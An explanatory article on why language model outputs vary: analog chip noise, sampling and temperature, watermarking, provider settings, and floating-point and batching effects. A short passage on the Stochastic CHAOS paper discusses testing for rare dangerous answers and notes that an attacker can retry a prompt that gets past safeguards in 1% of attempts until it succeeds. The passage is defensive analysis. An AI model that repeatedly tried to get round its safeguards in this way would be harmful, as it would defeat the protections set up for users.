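Analog chips exist because physical circuits can very efficiently multiply a matrix (a table of weights) by a vector (a list of inputs), which is most of the computation in a network's forward pass. A digital chip has to fetch the weights from memory and multiply them one group at a time. An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny device, meaning how easily current flows through it, and does the multiplication there. The devices sit at the crossings of a grid of wires called a crossbar.

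The first middle neuron of the hand-worked network has weights 0.5 and −1 and bias 0.5, and its inputs were 2 and 1. Suppose that an input of 1 corresponds to 0.1 volts and a weight of 1 to a conductance of 10 microsiemens. The chip would then calculate the neuron's total as follows:

1. Before any input arrives, a programming circuit sets the conductances. Conductance can't be negative, so each neuron gets a "plus" column for positive weights and a "minus" column for negative ones. The weight 0.5 becomes 5 microsiemens in the plus column, the weight −1 becomes 10 in the minus column, and the bias becomes another 5 in the plus column.
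2. Digital-to-analog converters put 0.2 and 0.1 volts on the two input rows. A third row, for the bias, always carries 0.1 volts.
3. By Ohm's law, the current through each device is its conductance times the voltage across it. The two devices in the plus column carry 1 and 0.5 microamperes, and the one in the minus column carries 1.
4. Currents that meet in a wire add up (Kirchhoff's current law), so the plus column delivers 1.5 microamperes without any adding circuit. Subtracting the minus column leaves 0.5.
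5. An analog-to-digital converter turns this current into bits. One microampere stands for 1, so the total is 0.5, as it was by hand.
6. Digital logic applies the rule that replaces negative totals with zero and sends the result to the next layer.

A large crossbar does this for hundreds of rows and columns at once. It also counts as analog under Maley's definition, since it represents a larger weight with a larger conductance. But the whole machine combines analog and digital parts. *Analog/Mixed-Signal Hardware Error Modeling*, a 2019 paper on analog hardware for deep learning, notes that storing and moving data still works best in digital form and that networks' inputs and outputs are often digital.

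Errors enter at nearly every step, and they differ in how they change over time.

| Source of error | When the error changes | What engineers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing: the device ends up at 5.1 microsiemens instead of 5 | When someone rewrites the weights; it also differs between chips | Measure the device and adjust it again |
| Drift: the conductance changes as the material ages | Gradually, over minutes to months | Rescale the outputs or rewrite the weights |
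| Read noise: the current fluctuates | On every run | Use larger signals or average several runs |
| Conversion: the converter rounds to the nearest level | Only when the current crosses from one level to another | Use a finer converter, which costs energy |

Drift can be large in phase-change memory, which stores a weight in the structure of a small piece of glassy material. A device's conductance falls roughly as a power of time. With an exponent of 0.05, which is typical for a device in its high-resistance state, it drops by about 29% between the first minute and the thousandth. Some devices drift faster than others, so a single correction factor cannot fix the whole crossbar.

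Converting a current to bits can remove noise or magnify it. Suppose the converter's levels are 0.1 microamperes apart. A current of 0.5 microamperes with noise of 0.02 always comes out as 0.5, so the noise disappears before it reaches the next layer. A current of 0.549 with the same noise sometimes comes out as 0.5 and sometimes as 0.6, so noise of 0.02 produces a difference of 0.1.

### When analog saves energy

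Analog chips are noisy, but as Borras, Klein and Fröning (2022) point out, noisy computations use less energy and, on a fixed power budget, less time. The electrical engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar compared electronics with the brain to work out when analog computation is more efficient than digital. *The impact of cells on electronics design*, in New Electronics, quotes his explanation that analog is more efficient at low precision because it uses physical functions that the technology already provides, while digital is more efficient at high precision. One such physical function is the addition of currents when two wires are joined.

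The advantage disappears at high precision because the energy an analog circuit needs rises steeply with precision. Heat makes the voltage on a capacitor fluctuate by about √(*kT*/*C*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* the temperature and *C* the capacitance. At room temperature, this is about 2 millivolts for a capacitor of one femtofarad. One more bit of precision requires half the noise, so the capacitor must be four times as large and takes four times the energy to charge. Going from 4 bits to 8 therefore takes 4⁴ = 256 times as much energy. A digital multiplier needs roughly four times as many gates for the same improvement, since the number of gates grows with about the square of the number of bits.

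If a 4-bit multiplication used 1 unit of energy in analog and 10 in digital (invented figures), an 8-bit one would use 256 in analog and about 40 in digital. On real chips, the precision above which digital uses less energy depends on the design, and the energy that converters use lowers it. Neural networks are good candidates for analog chips because many still work well with weights of only four bits.

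Sarpeshkar (1998), in *Analog Versus Digital*, concluded that the most efficient machine mixes analog and digital computation and spreads information over many wires, each with only moderate precision. He proposed that the brain probably works this way, and that this helps explain how it runs on 12 watts. A crossbar chip with digital logic between its layers has a similar design.

### How accurate analog chips are

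In 2023, IBM researchers ran a speech-recognition network on chips that stored its 45 million weights in more than 100 million imperfect phase-change devices. It got about 9.3% of words wrong, compared with about 7.5% for the same network in digital software, a noticeable but moderate loss of accuracy.

Language models have proved harder to adapt. In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Julian Büchel and colleagues at IBM found that ordinary language models on simulated analog hardware were less accurate than digital versions with 4-bit weights. They then trained two small models, Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 1B, further while simulating the hardware's noise and rounding. With the noise still present, the adapted models performed about as well as digital models with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Because the noise was simulated, the result can't show how a real chip would age, but it suggests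 that a language model can be trained to tolerate noise in its arithmetic.

Analog circuits can also reach high precision by working in several passes. In 2025, Zhong Sun and colleagues at Peking University solved systems of equations with 16 × 16 matrices to 24-bit precision, using memory devices with only eight conductance levels each. One circuit produced a rough solution, and others measured the remaining error so that the next pass could correct it. To measure the error precisely, the researchers split each number across several devices, much as in Lewis's mechanical odometer, so the extra precision came partly from representing numbers digitally.

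### Copying a network and "mortal computation"

Because digital weights can be copied exactly, an operator can run the same function on 10,000 processors. The copies can also learn together by training on different data and combining the changes to their weights.

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton described what he called mortal computation, in which a neural network would run on cheap analog hardware with no two devices quite alike. The network would learn on one device and come to rely on its quirks, so the weights would be of little use on any other device, and the learned function would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton thought this might be worth accepting if the aim was to run a very large network on a few watts.

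Distillation could still pass on what such a network had learned, by training a second network to imitate the first one's outputs. But this takes many examples and gives only an approximate copy. Hinton later came to see exact copying as a great advantage of digital systems over brains, since thousands of identical models can share what each has learned far faster than people can teach one another.

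Current analog chips are only partly mortal in Hinton's sense. Their weights usually come from a digital file, and engineers can write the same file to a replacement chip. The new chip will have different writing errors, so it will compute a slightly different function. A chip whose weights were also trained on its own analog hardware would be much closer to Hinton's idea.

### What would change if language models ran on analog chips

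Large language models would be analog if they ran on analog chips instead of digital ones. They would also no longer be deterministic in any practical sense, because nobody can record or restore the state of every atom in the chip, even if that state would arguably determine the output. Thermal noise, unlike a pseudorandom generator, has no seed that an engineer could reuse.

How much read noise matters depends on how close the decision is. Suppose the hand-worked network runs on an analog chip, and noise shifts the difference between its two final scores by random amounts that follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With inputs of 2 and 1, "cat" leads by 0.5, and noise would reverse the answer about once in 3.5 million runs. With inputs of 1.66 and 1, "dog" leads by only 0.01, so the chip would answer "dog" in about 54% of runs and "cat" in 46%. Nobody could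 predict the next run's answer with certainty, but anyone who knew the scores and the noise could calculate these percentages.

Repeating the calculation and averaging the scores restores most of the lost certainty. If the chip ran the second example 100 times, the typical error of the average would fall to 0.01, and the average would favour "dog" with a probability of about 84%. With 10,000 runs, the average would be practically certain to favour "dog", but the digital calculation would use far fewer resources.

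Averaging on one chip can't remove writing errors or drift, however, because they hardly change between runs. The average converges to the function this chip computes, and with a lead as small as 0.01, that function could easily give "cat". An operator who wanted the original function would have to recalibrate the chip or average over several chips with independent errors. For a language model, tests on one chip would not show exactly how the same model behaves on another, although both could be equally accurate overall.

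## Randomness added on purpose by sampling

A chatbot often answers the same question in different words, even though thermal noise does not alter a language model's arithmetic on a digital chip. This is usually because the software picks each token at random. The forward pass only computes the logits. A separate, much smaller step then turns them into probabilities and draws a token. In slides on text generation, the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026) uses the prompt "The capital of Germany is". If the program drew the next token 10,000 times, it would pick "Berlin" most of the time.

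### From logits to probabilities

The formula that turns logits into probabilities is called softmax:

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

Here *zᵢ* is the logit of token *i*, *T* is the temperature, and exp(*x*) is *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *x*. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The cat sat on the", with logits of 2 for "mat", 1 for "floor" and 0 for "roof". At temperature 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probability of "mat" is therefore 7.39 / 11.11, or about 0.67. Other temperatures give these rounded values:

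| Temperature | "mat" | "floor" | "roof" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Temperature changes how much more likely one token is than another, but not their ranking. If one token's logit is higher than another's by *d*, it is exp(*d*/*T*) times as likely at temperature *T*. The logit for "mat" is 1 higher than the logit for "floor", so "mat" is 1.65 times as likely at temperature 2, 2.72 times as likely at temperature 1 and about 22,000 times as likely at temperature 0.1. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so programs skip the draw and use greedy decoding.

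In a real vocabulary, many unlikely tokens can add up to a significant probability. If 200,000 unsuitable tokens each had a probability of one in ten million, the program would pick one of them 2% of the time, or about once every 50 tokens. Two common cutoffs prevent this. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds *p*. The program then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. In the three-token example, top-k sampling with *k* = 2 at temperature 1 removes "roof" and raises "mat" to 0.73 and "floor" to 0.27.

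Top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, while top-p keeps more tokens when the probabilities are more evenly spread. If temperature is applied before the cutoff, top-p with *p* = 0.85 keeps only "mat" at temperature 0.5, "mat" and "floor" at temperature 1, and all three tokens at temperature 2.

### Where the random numbers come from

To draw a token, a program lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1. At temperature 1, "mat" covers 0 to 0.665, "floor" covers 0.665 to 0.910, and "roof" covers the rest. The program then takes a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose stretch contains it.

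That number normally comes from a pseudorandom generator. With seed 7, the simple generator described earlier gives 6, 1, 8 and 11. Dividing these by 16 gives 0.375, 0.0625, 0.5 and 0.6875. Four draws of the next token then give "mat", "mat", "mat" and "floor", and anyone who starts from seed 7 will get the same four words. Seed 8 gives "floor", "mat", "mat" and "floor". The generators in real software have far longer sequences but work on the same principle.

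If nobody sets a seed, the software usually gets a fresh one from the operating system, which builds it from hard-to-predict events, such as the exact timing of disk accesses. Two runs then differ because their seeds differ. The seed is part of the program's complete input, so sampling is deterministic in the sense used here, even though a user who never sees the seed can't reproduce the answer.

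As with throws of a die, the totals over many draws are easy to predict. In 10,000 draws at temperature 1, "mat" would come up between about 6,560 and 6,745 times with 95% probability. A single forward pass gives the probability needed to calculate this range.

A fixed seed repeats the answer only if the probabilities also repeat exactly. Suppose a rounding difference moves the boundary between "mat" and "floor" from 0.66524 to 0.66525. About one draw in 100,000 will land between the two values, and the same random number will then pick a different word. Shared servers produce such rounding differences, so temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers there either.

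A computed choice can look random, as text watermarks show. Anthropic began watermarking text from its Claude models in 2026, as new EU rules on marking AI-generated content took effect. The company says readers cannot tell marked text from unmarked text. Raschka explains that the software combines a secret key with the most recent tokens to make a seed, uses the seed to give every candidate token a pseudorandom score, and makes tokens with favourable scores more likely to be drawn. Anyone with the key can recompute the scores and check whether a text contains more favourable tokens than chance would produce.

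The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed a related scheme in 2022 that needs no separate random draw. The key and the preceding tokens determine a number *r* between 0 and 1 for each candidate token, and the program picks the token with the highest value of *r* raised to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the token's probability. If *r* is 0.5 for "mat", 0.9 for "floor" and 0.3 for "roof", the results are about 0.35, 0.65 and nearly 0, so the program writes "floor". Across many different contexts, the program picks each token about as often as ordinary sampling would, so the output looks random to anyone without the key. Someone who has the key, the model and the prompt can calculate every word.

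### What providers let users set

Software developers use commercial models through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt and various settings. Temperature used to be one of these settings almost everywhere, but Anthropic has been withdrawing it. In an older API reference, Anthropic offered temperatures from 0 to 1, with 1 as the default, and warned that even temperature 0 would not be fully deterministic. On Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, the API returns an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than the default. In its migration guide, Anthropic recommends steering these models with prompts instead, and notes that temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs.

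The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can reject the same three settings, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Some older models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, still accept them, though Anthropic warns that using them may leave the text without a reliable watermark. Anthropic doesn't list a seed among the sampling settings. Developers using the newest Opus models therefore can't turn sampling off or repeat a particular draw.

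OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide describes answers from the Chat Completions API as non-deterministic by default. To get "(mostly) deterministic" answers, developers send the same seed each time and keep the prompt and every other setting identical. Each response also includes a system fingerprint, which OpenAI's instructions, first published in 2023, describe as a code identifying the combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration behind the answer. If the fingerprint changes between two requests, something on OpenAI's side may have changed too.

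OpenAI's seed setting may not remain available for long. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that the newer Responses API has no seed setting and that the one in Chat Completions is marked as deprecated, meaning due for removal. This is a user's report, not an announcement by OpenAI. Another participant considers the seed pointless anyway because the models' token probabilities differ from run to run.

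Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, demonstrates the feature with three requests that share the seed 42. The answers are much more alike than they are without a seed. But Microsoft doesn't guarantee identical answers, and says they still commonly vary somewhat even when both the seed and the fingerprint match. It adds that requests that allow longer answers tend to be less repeatable, presumably because each extra token is another chance for the answers to diverge.

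The documentation for the software library TanStack lists temperature and top-p settings for Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, and a temperature setting for Anthropic. Its table shows what the settings are called, but not which models accept them. People who run a model with downloadable weights on their own computer do not depend on providers' policies and can choose and record the temperature, cutoffs and seed themselves.

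### Why developers want randomness

One reason to sample is that greedy decoding can produce dull, repetitive text. Ari Holtzman and colleagues, who introduced top-p sampling, found that greedy decoding and related methods tend to get stuck repeating phrases. A phrase that has already appeared twice often becomes more likely to appear a third time, and a program that always picks the top token cannot break the loop. Sampling also lets a user who dislikes one slogan or story ask for another.

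Sampling is also useful for hard problems, because it allows several different attempts. If a model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, 20 independent attempts have about an 88% chance of including at least one success. This works best when a program can check the answers, for example by running code against tests. Without a checker, one can take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Repeating greedy decoding 20 times would not help, because it would produce the same attempt each time, apart from stray differences caused by rounding.

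Training by reinforcement learning depends on the variety that sampling produces. In a common method, the model writes several answers to one problem, a program scores them, and training makes answers that score above the average more likely and those below it less likely. Suppose two of eight answers are right and score 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.25, so each right answer counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. If all eight answers were identical, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from that problem.

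### Does deterministic inference hide what a model can do?

The January 2026 paper *Stochastic CHAOS* uses these advantages to argue against determinism. Thinking Machines had shown how to make a model on a shared server return exactly the same output each time it receives the same prompt. Tanmay Joshi, Amitava Das and their co-authors object that a language model represents a distribution of possible answers to each prompt. In their view, returning one fixed answer hides the model's uncertainty, some of its abilities and its rare failures.

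Greedy decoding can give an answer that the model would give only a minority of the time under sampling. Suppose a model is asked whether a comment is sarcastic. Under sampling, 40% of its replies begin with "This", and all of those classify the comment as sincere. Another 35% begin with "Sarcastic" and 25% with "Yes", and all of these classify it as sarcastic. Greedy decoding picks "This", the most likely first word, so it always answers "sincere", although 60% of sampled replies would answer "sarcastic". If "sarcastic" is correct, the greedy answer is always wrong, while a majority vote over nine samples is right about 73% of the time.

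*Stochastic CHAOS* looks for this effect in three sets of experiments.

| Test | Greedy decoding | Sampling | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded questions from GLUE, a language-understanding benchmark | One answer | Majority vote of 10 | Rewording usually cost the sampled answers less accuracy |
| BESSTIE, reviews and Reddit comments labelled for sentiment and sarcasm | One answer | Majority vote of 16 | Greedy accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points lower for most models |
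| InstruSum, news summaries with instructions on content, length and style | One summary | Best of 8 | Success rose from 48% to 64% for LLaMA-3 and from 49% to 68% for Mixtral-8×22B |

For the GLUE test, the researchers divided each of 17 models' accuracy on reworded questions by its accuracy on the originals. GPT-4o scored between 0.87 and 0.93 with sampling, depending on the task, and between 0.75 and 0.84 with greedy decoding. Among the exceptions, the small model Vicuna-7B did slightly better with greedy decoding when judging the sentiment of film reviews. The ratio can be high even when accuracy is low. A method that falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.90, while one that falls from 95% to 76% scores only 0.80 despite giving more right answers.

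In the BESSTIE results, voting over a model's samples helped most when the samples partly agreed, where the majority label could be correct even if greedy decoding gave a wrong one. Voting added little when nearly all the samples agreed or when they were spread almost evenly over the possible labels. Stronger models also tended to gain less. LLaMA-3 70B, one of the largest models in the test, gained at most about 5 points on sentiment and 10 on sarcasm, compared with 15 and 18 for the older LLaMA-2 13B. These are old models by late 2026, so the gains for current ones could well be smaller.

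In both comparisons, greedy decoding gets one attempt while sampling gets 10 or 16, so the methods differ in number of attempts as well as in randomness. Some of the gain may come from voting over many attempts, and little of it from the randomness of any single answer. Comparing one greedy answer with one sampled answer would help separate the two effects. The InstruSum experiment includes a single-sample policy, but the paper's breakdown of the results leaves it out.

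Sampling has a further advantage on InstruSum because the program picks the best of eight summaries using the same scores that later decide whether the summary counts as a success. This is a sensible way to get a good summary if the scoring program is available in practice, but it exaggerates the benefit an ordinary user would see from sampling. Even with this advantage, LLaMA-3's success rate reached only 64%. If it had an independent 48% chance of success on every attempt at every article, eight attempts would nearly always include a success, so its failures were probably concentrated on certain difficult articles.

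The paper also seems unfinished in places. A figure on accuracy and sample count is still labelled "Placeholder". The text gives the best models' gains on InstruSum as 10 to 13 points, but the results table shows gains of 16 and 19. For LLaMA-3 8B on GLUE, the paper gives a range of 0.89 to 0.96 and then lists values of 0.80 and 0.86. The general finding that several samples beat one greedy answer agrees with earlier work on self-consistency, but the exact sizes of the gains deserve little weight.

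Even if every number were right, the experiments would be evidence against greedy decoding, not against determinism. A program can keep the temperature at 0.7, draw 16 answers with 16 different seeds and record the seeds. If the forward pass gives exactly the same probabilities each time, as it does with the method from Thinking Machines, each answer and the result of the vote can be repeated, and the 16 answers are as varied as before. *Stochastic CHAOS* itself separates deliberate sampling from accidental numerical differences, and it accepts that exact repetition is indispensable for debugging, for checking that an update has broken nothing, and for some kinds of reinforcement learning. It criticizes determinism as the default for testing and deploying models, which in its experiments means greedy decoding.

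Their warning about tests still holds. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 1,000 samples. A company that samples answers to that prompt a million times a day would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers daily. A test with one greedy answer will probably miss the problem, and repeating that test won't help. Testers would need about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once. Recording the seeds makes such a test more useful, because engineers can replay a dangerous answer and study how it arose.

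Joshi and his co-authors also worry that determinism helps attackers, since a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards once will work every time. Randomness offers limited protection. An attacker whose prompt works in 1% of attempts needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of success, and software can make those attempts automatically. An operator can also give each request a new seed and keep it secret. Attackers then face the same variation as with any other sampling, but the operator can still reproduce each answer.

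## How rounding and batching give the same request different numbers

Reusing a recorded seed gives the same answer only if the forward pass produces the same probabilities again. On a shared server it often doesn't, because the order in which the server adds rounded numbers can change.

### Why the order of addition matters

Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it rounds 1000 + 4 to 1000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 8, and it rounds 1000 + 8 to 1010. Exact addition is associative, meaning that (*a* + *b*) + *c* always equals *a* + (*b* + *c*). Floating-point addition is not, because the computer rounds after each step.

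In a more extreme example from Thinking Machines, a short program adds 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is 0, but the program gets 102 different totals, all within about 10⁻¹⁶ of 0.

Those errors are tiny because the program uses 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. Language models mostly use shorter formats, which save memory and time:

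| Format | Bits for sign, exponent and digits | Step size just above 1 | Smallest positive whole number that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| float32 (32 bits) | 1, 8, 23 | 0.00000012 | 16,777,217 |
| float16 (16 bits) | 1, 5, 10 | 0.00098 | 2,049 |
| bfloat16 (16 bits) | 1, 8, 7 | 0.0078 | 257 |

In bfloat16, 256 + 1 falls halfway between 256 and 258, the two nearest values the format can represent, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. So (256 + 1) + 1 is 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) is 258. Many developers accept this coarseness because bfloat16 covers nearly the same range as float32, whereas float16 stops at 65,504.

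Kernels usually limit these errors by adding in 32 bits and rounding only the total to 16 bits. Adding in a different order then changes the total by perhaps one part in a million, and the final rounding often removes the difference. But occasionally the two totals fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. In bfloat16, a total of 1.00390613 becomes 1, while 1.00390637 becomes 1.0078125. Rounding has increased a difference of 0.00000024 more than 30,000-fold, and the next layer takes the result as its input. A model with 8 billion weights computes more than a million such totals for every token, so some will almost certainly land near a boundary.

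### Do parallel processors add in a random order?

Rounding explains why the order of addition matters, but not why that order would change between two identical requests. A common explanation is that graphics processors run many calculations at once. A large one has more than a hundred cores, and if each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes, the order depends on tiny differences in timing. This kind of addition is called an atomic add, and the hardware guarantees that every result is included in the total but doesn't guarantee the order.

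*The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls this explanation incomplete. Horace He of Thinking Machines multiplied two 2,048 × 2,048 matrices of random bfloat16 numbers on a graphics processor, then repeated the multiplication 1,000 times, and every result matched the first bit for bit. The processor worked in parallel and rounded its results each time, so parallelism and rounding alone can't explain the variation.

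The results match because the kernel doesn't need atomic adds. If it has 500 lists of 100 numbers to add up, it can give each core whole lists, so no core waits for another. If there is only one list, five cores can each add 20 numbers, and one core can then add the five subtotals in a fixed order, no matter which core finished first. This adds very little time, so most neural network libraries now work this way. He found that a typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. They are more common in training, where a widely used method for calculating weight changes in attention relies on them.

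*God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also describes atomic adds as uncommon when language models generate text, but there are exceptions. vLLM is a popular open-source program that runs language models on servers. Its documentation page *Batch Invariance* indicates that vLLM normally uses atomic adds for LoRA, a method that adapts a model with a small set of extra weights. In its deterministic mode, vLLM instead adds eight subtotals in a fixed order.

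*Recency Is the Wrong Axis* (2026) reports a clearer exception. On Nvidia's GH200 processors, an identical calculation repeated within the same program matched bit for bit at only 30% of text positions. Turning on the deterministic setting in PyTorch, the programming library, made no difference. The paper traces the problem to an attention kernel in Nvidia's cuDNN library. Disabling that kernel made repeated runs match at every position and didn't slow text generation. Engineers therefore can't assume a kernel is deterministic, but they can easily check by running it repeatedly on the same input.

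### From server load to the last digit

On most servers, the order of addition changes for a more predictable reason:

1. Users' requests arrive and finish at different times. To use the processor efficiently, the server processes all active requests together and can add or remove requests after every token.
2. The batch size therefore changes with the number of users, even in the middle of an answer.
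3. The software chooses the fastest way to divide the work for the current batch size.
4. A different division puts different numbers into each subtotal, which changes the rounding.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, illustrate this with a two-core processor adding a list of four numbers. Suppose the numbers are 1000, 4, 4 and 4, and the processor keeps three significant digits. If there is only one list, the kernel splits it between the cores. One core rounds 1000 + 4 to 1000, the other gets 4 + 4 = 8, and the total of 1008 rounds to 1010. If there are four lists, the kernel can use both cores without splitting any list, so it gives each core whole lists to add from left to right. The same four numbers now add up to 1000, because each 4 is lost to rounding as it is added. The processor is deterministic in both cases, since repeating either calculation gives the same total.

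He tested the same effect on a real processor. He multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, then multiplied 2,048 rows, including the original one, by the same matrix. The two results for the original row differed by as much as 1,669.25. This test exaggerates the problem, because it adds products as large as a million that mostly cancel out. But the difference is the same in every run on the same hardware and software, so it comes from the batch size, not chance.

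Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-42* that other requests affect each token's result only through the way the processor groups its additions. Other users' words do not enter the calculation, so a user whose answer changes at a busy time is not receiving part of somebody else's conversation. Horace He notes that models served from ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips vary for the same reason as those on graphics processors.

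A kernel is batch-invariant if a request's results are bit-for-bit identical whatever else is in the batch. For a whole system to be batch-invariant, the results must also not depend on how the server splits up the request.

### Normalization, matrix multiplication and attention

Many steps in a forward pass, such as replacing negative totals with zero, handle each number separately and so give the same result in any batch. The order of addition matters in three operations that combine long lists of numbers.

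Normalization keeps activations from becoming too large or too small as they pass from layer to layer. A common version, RMSNorm, squares a token's activations, averages the squares and divides each activation by the square root of that average. A token often has several thousand activations. If the batch contains many tokens, each core can add up the squares for whole tokens. If it contains only a few, this would leave some cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each token's activations among several cores.

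Matrix multiplication takes up most of the computing time. Kernels divide the table of results into rectangular tiles and assign each tile to a core. A table with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, divided into tiles of 128 by 128, has 64 tiles. On the 114-core processors that Gond and his co-authors used, 50 cores would be idle. Each result in the table is the sum of a list of *K* products. A split-K kernel would cut every list in half, which makes 128 pieces of work but changes the order of addition. The order may also change in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in one instruction. Different instructions suit different batch sizes, and they may add the numbers within a block in different orders.

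Attention brings in information from earlier in the text. For each new token, the model calculates how relevant every earlier token is and takes a weighted average of the information stored about them in the KV cache (short for "keys and values"). When a model writes one token at a time for a few users, this stored context is the main thing a kernel can divide among cores. With 1,000 stored tokens, it might give 250 to each of four cores, whereas on a busy server one core might handle all 1,000. *God Does Not Play Dice* includes a kernel that uses the batch size directly to calculate the number of splits.

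The way the server splits up the user's own text also affects attention. The server can process many prompt tokens at a time (prefill), but it must write the answer one token at a time (decoding). It may also cut a long prompt into chunks, or reuse the stored context when a new prompt starts the same way as an old one. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and 80 tokens are already in the cache when another 48 arrive. If it handles the old and new tokens separately, it needs five blocks, three for the old tokens and two for the new, whereas it needs only four if all 128 arrive together. The model therefore adds the numbers for the same text in different groups.

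*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared complete sets of logits from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. In vLLM's default mode, the logits matched bit for bit in only 177 of 296 comparisons between different batches. Logits from decoding matched those from a prefill of the same text in only 53 of 384 pairs. These differences may be far too small to change a word, but they show that exact repetition isn't reliable unless the system is designed for it.

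Large models also run on several processors, each of which calculates part of a total, and a step called all-reduce combines the parts. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detent* that the software normally picks a method for this step according to the number of bytes to send, which grows with the batch. So even if every processor calculates its part in a fixed order, the batch size can change the final total.

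### Expert routing

Rounding can have a bigger effect in a mixture-of-experts model, such as the larger gpt-oss model, which has 128 experts per layer. Suppose the fourth-ranked expert, the last one selected, has a score of 1.50001 and the fifth has 1.50000. If rounding lowers the fourth expert's score by 0.00002, the fifth is selected instead and the token goes through different neurons. The two experts have learned different weights, so their outputs can differ by much more than a rounding error. If the four selected experts have roughly equal scores, the switch replaces about a quarter of that step's weighted output.

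This kind of switch disappears if the scores are the same every time, but switches caused by capacity limits are harder to prevent. Some systems limit how many tokens each expert can process per batch, so that no expert holds up the others. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the experts a token uses can then depend on the other text the server is processing. If an expert has room for 100 tokens and 120 are assigned to it, 20 of them have to skip it or go to another expert. On a less busy server, the same 120 tokens might have been spread across separate batches with room for all of them.

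Here, the content of other users' requests does affect the result, because it determines which experts are full. This would happen even if computers never rounded anything, so fixing the order of addition doesn't solve it. Xin and his co-authors therefore restrict their guarantee to models in which each request's output depends mathematically only on its own input. An operator can meet this condition by removing the limit and letting busy experts take longer. Companies seldom describe their servers in enough detail for outsiders to know how often commercial models reach capacity limits.

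Some 8-bit number formats also let one request affect another. Eight bits cover only a small range of values, so the software multiplies the activations by a scale factor before rounding them. If it sets one factor for the whole batch, an unusually large activation in one request changes the rounding in all the others. Xin and his co-authors recommend using a separate factor for each token or fixing the factor in advance.

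### Different chips and software versions

The same model can also produce different numbers on different hardware. Two kinds of chip may round a single addition identically but use different tiles and splits because they have different numbers of cores. A software update can change the splits on the same chip. He expects his single-row test to give a different discrepancy on another processor or PyTorch version, but the same one each time on any given setup.

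Greedy decoding can also give different outputs when the same model is split among more or fewer processors, as *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes. With two processors, the order of adding their subtotals doesn't matter, because *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* even with rounding. With four, the software could calculate ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d* or (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*), and the results may differ. Even if every kernel is batch-invariant, moving from two processors to four changes how much of each sum a processor handles, which changes the rounding.

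These differences matter most to people who want to check someone else's results. *DiFR* notes that companies often run models on several types of processor with custom kernels. Two requests from the same customer might go to different machines, and a researcher who downloads the same weights might not be able to reproduce either answer exactly. Users can detect some of these changes with OpenAI's system fingerprint, but it doesn't undo them.

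### Fixing the order of addition

The most direct remedy is a batch-invariant kernel, which uses the same order of addition for every batch size. In the example with two cores, it would always split 1000, 4, 4 and 4 into two pairs, so the total would be 1010 whether the list was alone or one of four. With four lists, the split creates extra work with no benefit, so ordinary kernels avoid it. A batch-invariant kernel could instead add every list from left to right and always get 1000, which would be less accurate here but equally reproducible.

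For normalization, He suggests giving each token to a single core even when the batch is small. Some cores will be idle, but a small batch doesn't take long anyway. Matrix multiplication can use one tile size and one type of instruction for all batches. He estimated that his batch-invariant version was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library. Gond and his co-authors found a much larger gap when they tested these kernels on matrices from Llama 3.1 8B. The kernels reached at most 194 trillion operations per second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard library.

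Attention needs a different solution, because using one core for a very long context would be too slow. He fixes the size of each split instead of the number of splits. Suppose a kernel always makes four equal splits. If it processes token 1,000 on its own, the boundaries fall after tokens 250, 500 and 750. If it processes token 1,000 as part of a chunk that ends at token 1,200, they fall after tokens 300, 600 and 900. With a fixed split size of 256, the boundaries fall after tokens 256, 512 and 768 in both cases, so the 1,000 tokens form three splits of 256 and one of 232.

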